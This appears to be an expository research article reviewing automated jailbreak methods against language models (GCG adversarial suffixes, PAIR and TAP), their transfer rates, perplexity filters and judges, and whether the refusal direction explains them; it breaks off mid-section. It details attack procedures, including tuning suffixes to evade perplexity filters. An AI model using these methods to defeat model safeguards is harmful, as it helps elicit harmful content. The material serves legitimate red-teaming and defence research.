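# Black-box automated jailbreak attacks and how far the refusal direction explains them

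## Refusal, access to a model, and what an explanation must show

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. People found most early jailbreaks by trying wordings by hand. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described a program that searches for jailbreaks on open models, whose weights anyone can download, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They found that the resulting strings also worked on commercial chatbots. That October, in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) used one language model to write jailbreaks for another and revise them based on the replies. Both methods can attack a commercial chatbot without access to its internals, and neither paper measured what the attack changes inside the model.

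In June 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that refusal in each of 13 open chat models depends on one direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while turning input into a reply. Erasing the direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This suggests that the attacks of 2023 may succeed because their wording keeps the model from activating that direction. Arditi and colleagues checked this for only one attack string on one small model, so the conjecture remained open for nearly every other attack.

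### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Developers first train it on text from the internet, which doesn't teach it to decline requests. They then train it further on human preferences between replies and on collections of harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. An attack could in principle interfere with either recognising harm or declining.

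Refusals of this kind tend to use a small stock of apologetic phrases that models learn, so many researchers count refusals by searching replies for those phrases. Newer training can make refusing harder to distinguish from complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a 2025 paper that compares OpenAI's models GPT-5 and o3, describes rewarding a model for safe and helpful output instead of training it to make a yes-or-no decision about the request. The model may then give a partial answer or a safe alternative. The paper reports better safety on ambiguous requests and less severe failures. Describing refusal as an on-off switch may fit such models less well than it fits the open models of 2023 and 2024.

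Developers of hosted chatbots also place filters around the model to screen the user's text, the reply or both. Mazeika and colleagues call filtering the most widely used defence in production. When a commercial service declines a request, the user usually cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter.

### The text around the request

Software puts the user's request into a fixed chat template before the model receives it. The template has a marker for the start of the user's turn, the request, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's reply. The tokens after the request are the same whatever the user typed. In this type of model, the computation at each token can use only that token and the ones before it. The computation at the markers after the request can therefore use the whole request, and the first word of the reply depends on what the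 model has computed by the last marker.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, measured how much these tokens matter. They gave three open models harmful requests, once with the full template and once without the tokens that follow the request.

| Model | Refusal rate, full template | Refusal rate, closing tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
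| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The request was complete in both conditions. Zhao and colleagues infer that a model may not form its refusal signal until it has processed the closing tokens. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis that safety decisions rely too heavily on information gathered in the template region. The figures support a weaker claim better than a strong one, because all three models still refused most harmful requests without the closing tokens. Removing those tokens also takes the prompt out of the format in which the model learned to refuse, which could weaken refusal by itself.

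The last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole input both matter in the study of refusal. Between them are the chat template tokens that follow the request. An ordinary user of a hosted chatbot controls the request but cannot delete the template. If the model computes refusal over these closing tokens, a jailbreak has to act indirectly, by changing the information they receive from the text before them.

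### Activations as arrows

At every token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token. Each layer adds to it twice. First, an attention component adds information from that position and earlier ones. Then a small network called an MLP adds the result of further computation at that position alone. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. An activation vector is the content of the stream at one position and one layer.

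Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic, so each activation can be drawn as an arrow on graph paper. Suppose the refusal direction points straight up, and a harmful request produces an arrow that runs 3 squares to the right and 4 up, which gives it a length of 5. Its projection onto the refusal direction, the part of the arrow that runs along that direction, is 4. Its cosine similarity with the direction is the projection divided by the length, which is 4/5, or 0.8. An arrow that runs 6 right and 8 up has twice the projection but the same cosine similarity. Projection therefore depends on the arrow's length as well as its alignment with the refusal direction, while cosine similarity measures only alignment, from 1 for arrows that point the same way, through 0 for arrows at right angles, to −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

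To erase the direction, a researcher subtracts the upward part and leaves an arrow of 3 right and 0 up. To add the direction, the researcher lengthens the upward part and leaves the rest alone. If r is an arrow of length 1 along the direction and x is the activation, then:

- projection = r · x
- cosine similarity = (r · x) / |x|
- activation after erasure = x − (r · x) r

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of erasing or adding it. They acknowledge that its meaning remains unclear and that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. The direction may be a mediator of refusal, meaning an internal variable through which an input affects behaviour, without being the only one. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes later work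 that found families of directions able to mediate refusal. It also describes how Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction, measured at the end of the user's request, from the refusal direction, measured at the end of the input.

### What attackers and researchers can reach

Black-box access lets someone only send prompts to a model and read its replies, for example through a company's API. White-box access lets them read and change the model's weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels of grey-box access between the two, such as an API that also returns the probabilities of output tokens.

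Some attacks use white-box access to one model and black-box access to another. An attacker uses an open model's internals to optimise a string that defeats that model's refusals, then sends the string to a closed model. Success on the closed model is an example of transfer, which means that an attack succeeds on a model or request it was not made for. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 arose this way. The closed model's reply alone is not enough to establish whether it failed for the same internal reason as the open one.

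Explaining an attack takes far more access to the model than carrying it out. Querying a model can show that a prompt works, and comparing many prompts can suggest which features of the wording matter. But queries cannot isolate the model from the filters around it, and Casper and colleagues warn that explanations based on queries alone often misidentify causes. The model's own explanations do not solve this problem, because the reasons language models give tend not to match the process that produced the answer.

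Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues reported in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) that companies often restrict professional outside evaluators to black-box access too, sometimes adding the model's written reasoning. Nearly all public evidence on the mechanism of refusal therefore comes from open models, although much of the concern about jailbreaks is about closed ones.

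### Counting successes

Automatic attacks need an automatic verdict. A judge is a classifier that reads the target model's reply, together with the harmful goal or the prompt, and returns yes or no. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, define the attacker's task in these terms: find any prompt for which the judge answers yes. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which it does. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, an attack produces N test prompts for a harmful behaviour y, the target model turns each prompt x into a reply f(x), and a classifier c returns 1 or 0:

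attack success rate = (1/N) × Σ c(f(x), y)

Researchers then average over behaviours to get a success rate, which depends partly on choices unrelated to the attack. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the limit on the target model's reply length could shift the rate by up to 30% under the phrase-matching measures of earlier papers, and they fixed the limit at 512 tokens. Judges also make mistakes, and some make many. A reply can avoid every stock refusal phrase and still contain nothing harmful, so measuring a fall in refusals is not the same as measuring a rise in successful attacks.

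Most experiments draw their requests from three datasets. AdvBench, from the July 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, contains 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 400 text-only and 110 involving images, and the HarmBench paper uses it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones on the same topics, which reveals when a model refuses merely because a topic sounds dangerous.

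JailbreakBench took 18% of its harmful requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. Because of this overlap, agreement between results on these sets is weaker confirmation than it appears.

### Five tests of an explanation

A mechanism can be real and still explain little about a given attack. Five questions separate the possibilities.

1. Does the attack change the internal signal? Researchers run a harmful request with and without the jailbreak and compare the projection or cosine similarity at the same position. Any added text disturbs the activations somewhat, so the comparison needs a control, such as random text of equal length. A drop that appears only with the jailbreak is still a correlation. Something else in the prompt may stop the refusal and lower the signal as a side effect.

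2. Does undoing the change undo the attack? The researcher leaves the jailbreak in place, restores the signal inside the model and looks for refusals to return. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) criticises earlier work for relying on observed correlations and for choosing the important layers only after deriving a direction. The criticism is too sweeping for Arditi and colleagues, who did intervene on plain requests, though on their attack string they only took measurements. Intervention has a trap of its own: enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse a question about yoga. A convincing experiment puts back roughly what the jailbreak took away and checks that the same dose leaves harmless requests alone.

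3. Does the account say why that wording changes the signal? A string of meaningless tokens and a plausible cover story might both lower it, the one by drawing the model's attention away from the request and the other by making the request look innocent. To report that the signal fell in both cases is to locate the effect. The link from the words to the signal still needs an explanation, and it may differ from attack to attack.

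4. Does it predict which attacks succeed or transfer? Fitting a mechanism to known successes is easy. A stricter trial measures the signal for prompts that no judge has scored, forecasts the outcomes and then compares. Transfer supplies a demanding case, because Zou and colleagues found that the same strings succeeded far more often against some commercial models than others. A good account would have said in advance which models would resist.

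5. Does it hold for models whose internals outsiders cannot read? The 13 models of Arditi and colleagues range from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and the researchers caution that their findings may not extend to untested models, particularly larger proprietary ones. An outsider cannot measure or restore a signal in those. What remains is indirect evidence, chiefly whether measurements on open models forecast how the same prompts fare on closed ones. Filters weaken even that, since a prompt may switch off refusal in the closed model and still fail because a filter catches the reply.

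## July 2023: suffixes found on open models work on commercial ones

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published an attack that adds a short string, called an adversarial suffix, to the end of an unchanged harmful request. The suffix usually looks like gibberish. An algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) finds it by changing one token at a time and keeping the changes that make an open model more likely to agree to the request. Earlier researchers had reported that automatic search did not reliably produce jailbreaks for chat models.

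### Making agreement the likely reply

An automatic search needs a score that improves as the attack gets closer to working. A judge's verdict gives little guidance, because it stays at "no" until the attack succeeds. Zou and colleagues instead scored each suffix by how probable it made a particular opening to the reply, a phrase that agrees and then restates the request. Earlier work had found that a model that has begun to agree usually goes on to answer. If x is the whole input, suffix included, and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the desired opening, the quantity to reduce is:

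loss(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x)

An opening with a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about 6.9, while one with a probability of one in two has a loss of about 0.7.

The opening restates the request because a search aimed only at a first word of agreement could find a suffix that changes the subject to something harmless, and the model would agree to that instead. Aiming at one complete harmful answer would also be a problem, because a request has many possible answers and the suffix would fit only that request.

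This objective has no term for refusal, so a suffix could reduce the loss by making the model classify the request as harmless, by weakening the link between detecting harm and declining, or by acting as an instruction about how to begin the response. Some of the suffixes Zou and colleagues found contain readable fragments that amount to such an instruction, while others have no obvious meaning. The 2023 success rates are not enough to distinguish these mechanisms.

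### Why the search needs an open model

Text comes in whole tokens, so the program has to change a suffix by swapping one token for another rather than adjusting it by small amounts. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, even a ten-token suffix allows hundreds of thousands of single swaps, and trying each one means running the model.

Gradients shorten this search. The program computes them by working backwards through the model's weights, and uses them to estimate how much every possible swap would change the loss. The estimates are rough because gradients describe the effect of a tiny change and a swap is a large one, so the program uses them only to draw up a shortlist. It then runs the model on a sample from the list, keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss and starts again.

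AutoPrompt, an earlier program, worked in much the same way but considered swaps at only one position per step. Considering all positions made GCG much more successful. In a test where the model had to output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded for 88% of strings on the open model Vicuna-7B, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded for 57% and AutoPrompt for 3%.

The backward calculation requires white-box access, so the attacker has to search on an open model. Chao and colleagues estimate that the search takes about 256,000 queries to the model for each request.

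### Several requests, several models

A suffix that works for one request on one model may depend on a quirk of that request's wording or that model's weights. To avoid this, Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix that reduced the total loss over 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They also summed the loss over several models, starting with two sizes of Vicuna and later adding two sizes of Guanaco. A suffix that works on all of them has to rely on something the requests and models have in common, and a model outside the set may share it. There was a precedent in research on image classifiers, where an altered image that fools one classifier often fools another.

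Suffixes generalized well to new requests. One made on Vicuna-7B alone worked for 98 of 100 requests not used in the search, and one made on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked for 84. Transfer between models is harder to predict. Vicuna and Guanaco both descend from Meta's LLaMA models, so a suffix that works on both may depend on something specific to that family. Zou and colleagues also saw transfer to commercial models rise during the first half of one search and decline in the second, although the loss on the source models did not rise. They interpreted the decline as a sign that the suffix was overfitting to the source models.

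### The transfer rates of 2023

The main test used 388 requests that the search had not used. The rates below are for versions of commercial models that the companies have long since replaced.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request and a plain cue to begin with agreement | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
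| Suffix from Vicuna, better of two | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| At least one of four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The first two rows are the baselines. The suffixes were far more effective than a plain cue to agree, but their effect differed sharply between models. The success rate barely changed on Claude 2. Joining suffixes together raised the rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, where more of the replies were questions about what the long string meant.

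The best-known figures come from the last row, where the attacker gets up to four attempts at each request. The attacker had more chances against PaLM-2, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight of its replies and counted a success if any one was harmful. Their text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, slightly higher than the figures in their table.

Zou and colleagues warned against reading the lower rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as proof that newer models were more robust. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so a suffix made on Vicuna may have been more likely to work on GPT-3.5. Claude's chat page, unlike the API, also seemed to screen the user's text before passing it to the model.

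Measured success rates also depend on how success is judged. Zou and colleagues defined success as a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, which may take human judgement to establish. Their automatic rule counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. This rule can count evasive replies as successes, and it counts a harmful answer as a refusal if the answer includes a warning about illegality. Chao and colleagues compared the rule with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 prompts and replies. The rule counted 23% of the failures as successes and missed 16% of the real successes.

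### Later tests found less transfer

Chao and colleagues ran their own transfer test for the July 2024 version of their paper. They made a separate suffix for each request on Vicuna-13B and sent the prompts that succeeded there to other models. The success rate was 57% on GPT-3.5, 4% on both GPT-4 and Gemini, and 0% on Llama-2 and both Claude models.

The success rates are low even though the prompts were chosen from those that had already worked on Vicuna, which should have favoured the attack. The exception is GPT-3.5, where the rate is higher than for any single short suffix in the 2023 table. This fits the suspicion about Vicuna's training data but doesn't prove it.

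In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) examined transfer among 13 open models. Open models suit the question better in one respect, since their weights stay fixed and a company can't quietly patch them. The researchers made three suffixes on each of three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used. They then measured how much each suffix increased the share of a target model's replies that the classifier Llama Guard classified as harmful. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had used to find them, which again should have helped the attack.

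Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero. Even within the Llama-2 family, suffixes did not transfer between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models in either direction.

Developers had trained the resistant models for safety on preferences between replies, whereas the more vulnerable models had learned to refuse mainly by imitating example replies. Meade and colleagues also trained three models of their own by imitation, all from the same Llama-2 base. One gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of plain requests across five sets, about as few as the preference-trained models, but GCG broke all three within the first few steps of the search. A model's refusal rate on plain requests is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond when a suffix is added.

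It is less clear that preference training itself makes the difference, because Meta's safety training for Llama-2-Chat was far more extensive than the imitation training. Meade and colleagues also stopped each search after a day, and some searches on the resistant models had produced no harmful reply by then. A longer search might have found stronger suffixes.

Meade, Patel and Reddy reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They conclude that GCG does not reliably find suffixes that transfer to most other models, but they do not claim that transferable suffixes don't exist. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), the journal version of their work, describes the suffixes as "not consistently transferable".

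### Where the gap comes from

Zou and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Chao and colleagues tested later versions, GPT-3.5 from November 2023 and GPT-4 from January 2024. The companies had time to respond in between. Zou and colleagues had shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and expected their printed examples to stop working. If a suffix failed on the later versions, the cause could be new training, a new filter or an unrelated update.

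The judges also differed. Both later tests used Llama Guard, which is stricter than the phrase rule. In the comparison with human experts, it counted only 7% of failures as successes but missed 47% of real successes. Even if the 34.5% success rate recorded on GPT-4 in 2023 had consisted entirely of real successes, Llama Guard would have reported only about 18%. Correcting the 2023 figure for the phrase rule's errors as well lowers the expected rate to about 10%, still more than double the 4% that Chao and colleagues found. The exact numbers are unreliable because the error rates come from a small sample of other replies, but the difference in judges probably explains much, but not all, of the gap on GPT-4.

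Selecting among suffixes also inflates success rates. GCG makes random choices, so two runs with the same settings produce suffixes of different strength. Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment on the source models, using the phrase rule, and made three suffixes for each model.

| Source model and requests | Zou and colleagues | Best of three suffixes | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
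| Vicuna-7B, requests used in the search | 100.0% | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Vicuna-7B, new requests | 98.0% | 93.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, requests used in the search | 88.0% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, new requests | 84.0% | 59.7% | 38.0% |

The best suffix comes close to the original figure in three of the four rows. The average is much lower on Llama-2. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) covers a larger sample of 1,200 suffixes, each made for a single request on the small open model Gemma-2-2B. Most also worked on some other requests, but their strength again varied widely.

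The best suffix matters most to an attacker, who can reuse it many times, but an explanation of the attack also has to account for weak suffixes. If a researcher measures activations only under a famous, unusually strong suffix, the results may not hold for the suffixes GCG usually produces.

### Filtering improbable text

Gibberish is easy to detect. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt of n tokens:

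log perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

If a model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Ordinary prose is fairly predictable, while a string of unrelated tokens has a very high perplexity. The researchers set the threshold at the highest value among the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, so the filter let all of those through. They also tried checking short stretches of the prompt separately, so that a long ordinary request couldn't hide a strange ending.

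Across five open models, at most 1% of the prompts with GCG suffixes passed. To counter this, Jain and colleagues made the search reduce perplexity as well as the original loss. As they gave perplexity more weight, the attack soon did no better than the plain request. This result applies to the search methods of 2023, and a better optimiser might reduce both.

The filter wrongly flagged about 6% of everyday instructions when it checked the whole text and 9% when it checked short stretches, and the rates were much higher with some models than others. Jain and colleagues thought that was too many for a service to reject outright and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences. Chao and colleagues later applied a perplexity filter to their transferred suffixes, and the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 57% to 1%.

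A filter of this kind blocks the prompt before it reaches the model, so a suffix's failure to transfer to a commercial service is weak evidence about what it would have done inside the model.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about how to describe transfer. Ball (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, calls it well established and links its success to how prompts and suffixes move activations relative to the refusal direction. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports GCG transfer rates of 15.5% on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4, both old models. Some of that 17% may not be due to the suffix, since GPT-4 complied with 8% of requests in the 2023 test without any attack.

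Newer commercial models appear much harder to attack this way. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) made suffixes on the open model Qwen3-4B and tested them on seven other models, counting only cases where the suffix had worked on Qwen3-4B. The success rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On larger Qwen models, it was roughly 22% to 36%.

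In *Snare* (2026), suffixes made on a base model stopped working entirely on a lightly retrained version of it. But the retraining was a defence against suffix attacks, so the result is only weak evidence that routine updates would also stop them.

The Qwen experiment also differs from the 2023 work because it tests prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. A suffix can fail there because the agent detects that the planted text did not come from its user and ignores it, even if the same suffix would have weakened a refusal.

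## Late 2023: language models that write jailbreaks, PAIR and TAP

In October 2023, Chao and colleagues published Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which an attacker model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target complies. PAIR's jailbreaks are written in ordinary prose, so they pass the perplexity filters that stop gibberish.

Prose attacks are harder to explain than suffix attacks. A GCG suffix leaves the request unchanged, so a researcher can compare the model's activations with and without the suffix. PAIR rewrites the request. If the activations then show a weaker signal of harm, the new wording may have disguised the harm, or the new request may be milder than the original.

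### PAIR's four steps

Each round of PAIR goes as follows.

1. Propose: the attacker model writes a candidate prompt meant to obtain the harmful content.
2. Query: the program sends the candidate to the target, which replies.
3. Judge: a judge reads the candidate and the reply, and returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure.
4. Refine: after a 0, the program adds the candidate, the reply and the score to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes a new candidate.

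The attacker receives the whole history and writes a short assessment of what to improve before each new attempt. The target receives only the latest candidate, as the first message of a new conversation, so it can't detect that the attacker is rephrasing the same request. A successful jailbreak is therefore a single self-contained message that researchers can send unchanged to other models.

The attacker's instructions come in three versions, based on logical appeal, authority endorsement and role-play. PAIR normally uses all three, and against the open model Vicuna it succeeded on 88 of 100 requests, compared with 82 for role-play alone. A collection of successful PAIR prompts could therefore be mostly role-play, and an explanation that fits the collection might not fit the other two approaches.

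The success rate also depends on the attacker model. Against Vicuna, the open model Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna itself on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's own safety training made it a worse attacker. It also followed the required output format less reliably. In another test with Mixtral, removing the worked examples from the attacker's instructions lowered the rate from 93% to 76%, and leaving out the written assessment lowered it to 87%. The full method scored 88% in the main test with the same attacker and target, so a difference of five or six points may be chance.

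### Ninety tries against 256,000

PAIR runs 30 separate conversations, called streams, of at most three rounds each, so it sends the target at most 30 × 3 = 90 queries per request. GCG uses 256,000 queries, about 2,800 times as many.

The two query counts measure different things. GCG runs its queries on the attacker's own copy of an open model, where no company can see them, and may then send a commercial service only the finished prompt. PAIR sends the service every candidate, including the failures. PAIR is still far faster and cheaper overall. Against Vicuna, it took an average of 34 seconds and cost about three cents per request, while GCG took 1.8 hours on a specialised processor.

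Most jailbreaks came from the first or second round of a stream. Very long streams did worse, because the attacker began to repeat itself. PAIR may therefore owe more to making many different attempts than to learning from refusals. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − p)^90

If p is 2%, the chance of at least one success is 84%. Real attempts are not independent, since those within a stream build on one another, but the arithmetic shows that an attack can have a high success rate even when the target refuses nearly every candidate. Researchers' collections of jailbreaks contain the few prompts that succeeded.

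### Results by target

The main test used the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, with Mixtral as the attacker and Llama Guard as the judge. For comparison, Chao and colleagues also tried ten of the most popular human-written jailbreak templates.

| Target | PAIR | Average queries per success | Hand-written templates, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 17% |
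| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 | 0% |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 13.7 | 0% |
| Claude-2 | 0% | none | 0% |

The averages cover only successful requests, so the low figure for Claude-1 is based on just three requests. The "twenty queries" in the paper's title holds for Vicuna here and, in a separate test on 50 AdvBench requests, for the three other models that PAIR broke often.

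The last three rows matter as much as the first four, because any explanation of why role-play works on Vicuna must also explain why it fails on Llama-2, which has a closely related base model. A failed request uses up the whole query budget, so a rate of zero on Claude-2 means that about 9,000 prompts failed. Chao and colleagues credit extensive safety training, which is a likely cause, but they don't say what the training changed. The resistant models may recognise a harmful request under any wording, or they may refuse at weaker hints of harm than the other models do.

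Some prompts can switch off Llama-2's refusals, but PAIR's attacker model seldom found one. In the AdvBench test, GCG broke Llama-2 on 54% of requests and PAIR on 10%. On JailbreakBench, GCG's rate on Llama-2 was only 2%, so the choice of requests and judge can account for most of a success rate.

### Transfer of PAIR's prompts

Chao and colleagues next took the prompts that had worked on GPT-4 or on Vicuna and sent each one to the other models.

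| New target | Prompts that worked on GPT-4 | Prompts that worked on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | | 27% |
| Gemini Pro | 44% | 25% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2% | 1% |
| Claude-1 | 2% | 1% |
| Claude-2 | 0% | 0% |

The prompts PAIR found by attacking Vicuna succeeded slightly less often on GPT-3.5 than GCG's suffixes, which had reached 57%. On GPT-4 and Gemini, where the suffixes had reached only 4%, the same PAIR prompts succeeded about six times as often. The prompts found by attacking GPT-4 transferred best, perhaps because only stronger prompts work on a harder target.

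Chao and colleagues attribute this to the meaning of their prompts. They argue that models with similar training data share weaknesses that readable text, like their prompts, can exploit. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Any explanation must also fit a simpler pattern in the table, where the models that resisted direct PAIR attacks also resisted the transferred prompts.

Readable prompts also survive filtering better. A perplexity filter reduced PAIR's success rate only from 88% to 81% on Vicuna and from 48% to 40% on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5 the rate fell from 51% to 17%, so some of the prompts were still improbable text. SmoothLLM, a defence that makes small random changes to copies of the prompt, reduced the rate more, from 88% to 39% on Vicuna and from 48% to 25% on GPT-4. A prompt that worked only through its general meaning should still work after a few characters change, so either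 the exact wording matters too or the changes also make the model less able to answer.

### TAP adds branching and pruning

In December 2023, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned PAIR's single line of attempts into a tree. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), has the attacker write several new versions of each prompt instead of one. An evaluator model then discards weak candidates twice in each round, once before the target sees them and once after. Three numbers set the size of the tree:

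- the branching factor is how many new versions the attacker writes of each prompt
- the width is how many prompts the program keeps at the end of a round
- the depth is the maximum number of rounds

Suppose the branching factor and the width are both 2, and the last round left prompts A and B. The attacker writes two versions of each, A1, A2, B1 and B2. The evaluator finds that B2 no longer asks for the same information as the original request, and deletes it. The program sends the other three to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10. A1 gets 3, A2 gets 7 and B1 gets 4. Only a 10 counts as a jailbreak, so the search continues. The width allows only two prompts, so the program drops A1, which has the lowest score, and starts the next round from A2 and B1. PAIR is the same procedure with a branching factor of 1 and no pruning.

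Mehrotra and colleagues compared PAIR and TAP on 50 AdvBench requests. Both methods used Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator, and GPT-4 also determined which attacks counted as successes. The PAIR figures are from the team's own reruns.

| Target | TAP | PAIR | Average queries, TAP | Average queries, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 94% | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 0% | 66.4 | 60.0 |
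| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 56% | 23.1 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 60% | 28.8 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% | 44% | 22.5 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 78% | 16.2 | 40.3 |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 86% | 16.2 | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 81% | 12.4 | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 24% | 116.2 | 55.0 |

TAP did better than PAIR on every model and usually needed fewer queries. Its advantage on Claude 3 Opus may come partly from extra attempts. PAIR averaged exactly 60 queries on Llama-2, where it never succeeded, so 60 was probably its limit, and TAP used well over 60 on Claude.

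Mehrotra and colleagues removed the additions one at a time to find out which mattered, with GPT-4-Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search 40 times per request and counted any success. Without pruning of off-topic prompts, it fell to 72%, a difference of six requests out of 50, and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. They attribute this drop to off-topic prompts, which can fill all the places at the end of a round and push out the useful ones. The large effect of branching agrees with PAIR's finding that many short streams beat a few long ones.

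TAP's prompts transferred about as well as PAIR's. Of the 45 that worked on GPT-4, 29 also worked on GPT-4-Turbo and 5 on Claude 3 Opus. For PAIR, the counts were 19 and 7 out of 30. None of the 285 prompts from TAP, PAIR and GCG transferred to Llama-2.

### What the judge lets through

PAIR's 48% on GPT-4 and TAP's 90% come from different judges as well as different methods. When Chao and colleagues compared judges with human experts, GPT-4 missed only 7% of real jailbreaks, against 47% for Llama Guard, but it counted 16% of failures as successes, against 7%. If half of a set of replies were real jailbreaks, Llama Guard would report a rate of about 30% and GPT-4 about 55%:

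reported rate = real rate × (1 − share missed) + (1 − real rate) × share wrongly counted

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as the judge because they thought it worse to count harmless replies as jailbreaks than to miss some jailbreaks, and because anyone can run an open model and reproduce the result.

The formula works for single replies but not for a search. If it applied to a search, Llama Guard could not have missed 47% of the jailbreaks on Vicuna and still reported a success rate of 88% there. The program keeps trying until the judge labels a reply a jailbreak, so a missed jailbreak only leads to another query, while a single false alarm ends the search and counts as a success. Misses therefore matter less than in a test with one reply per request, and false alarms can matter more. Llama Guard's false alarms cannot be spread evenly over all failures, though, since it gave none in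 roughly 9,000 replies from Claude-2. They probably come from borderline replies rather than clear refusals.

A second experiment with TAP clearly shows the disagreement between judges. Mehrotra and colleagues placed Llama Guard behind each target as a filter that replaced any reply it classified as unsafe with a refusal. With GPT-4 as the judge, TAP still succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4 and 96% of requests to GPT-4o. Llama Guard had classified all of those successful replies as safe, so nearly all of them would have counted as failures if it had been the judge, as it was in the main PAIR test. Human readers would have to decide which classifier was right. Mehrotra and colleagues report that they read TAP's results without the filter themselves and reached similar conclusions.

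### Ending a refusal and obtaining an answer

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examined a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The jailbreak's developers had claimed a 43% success rate on GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

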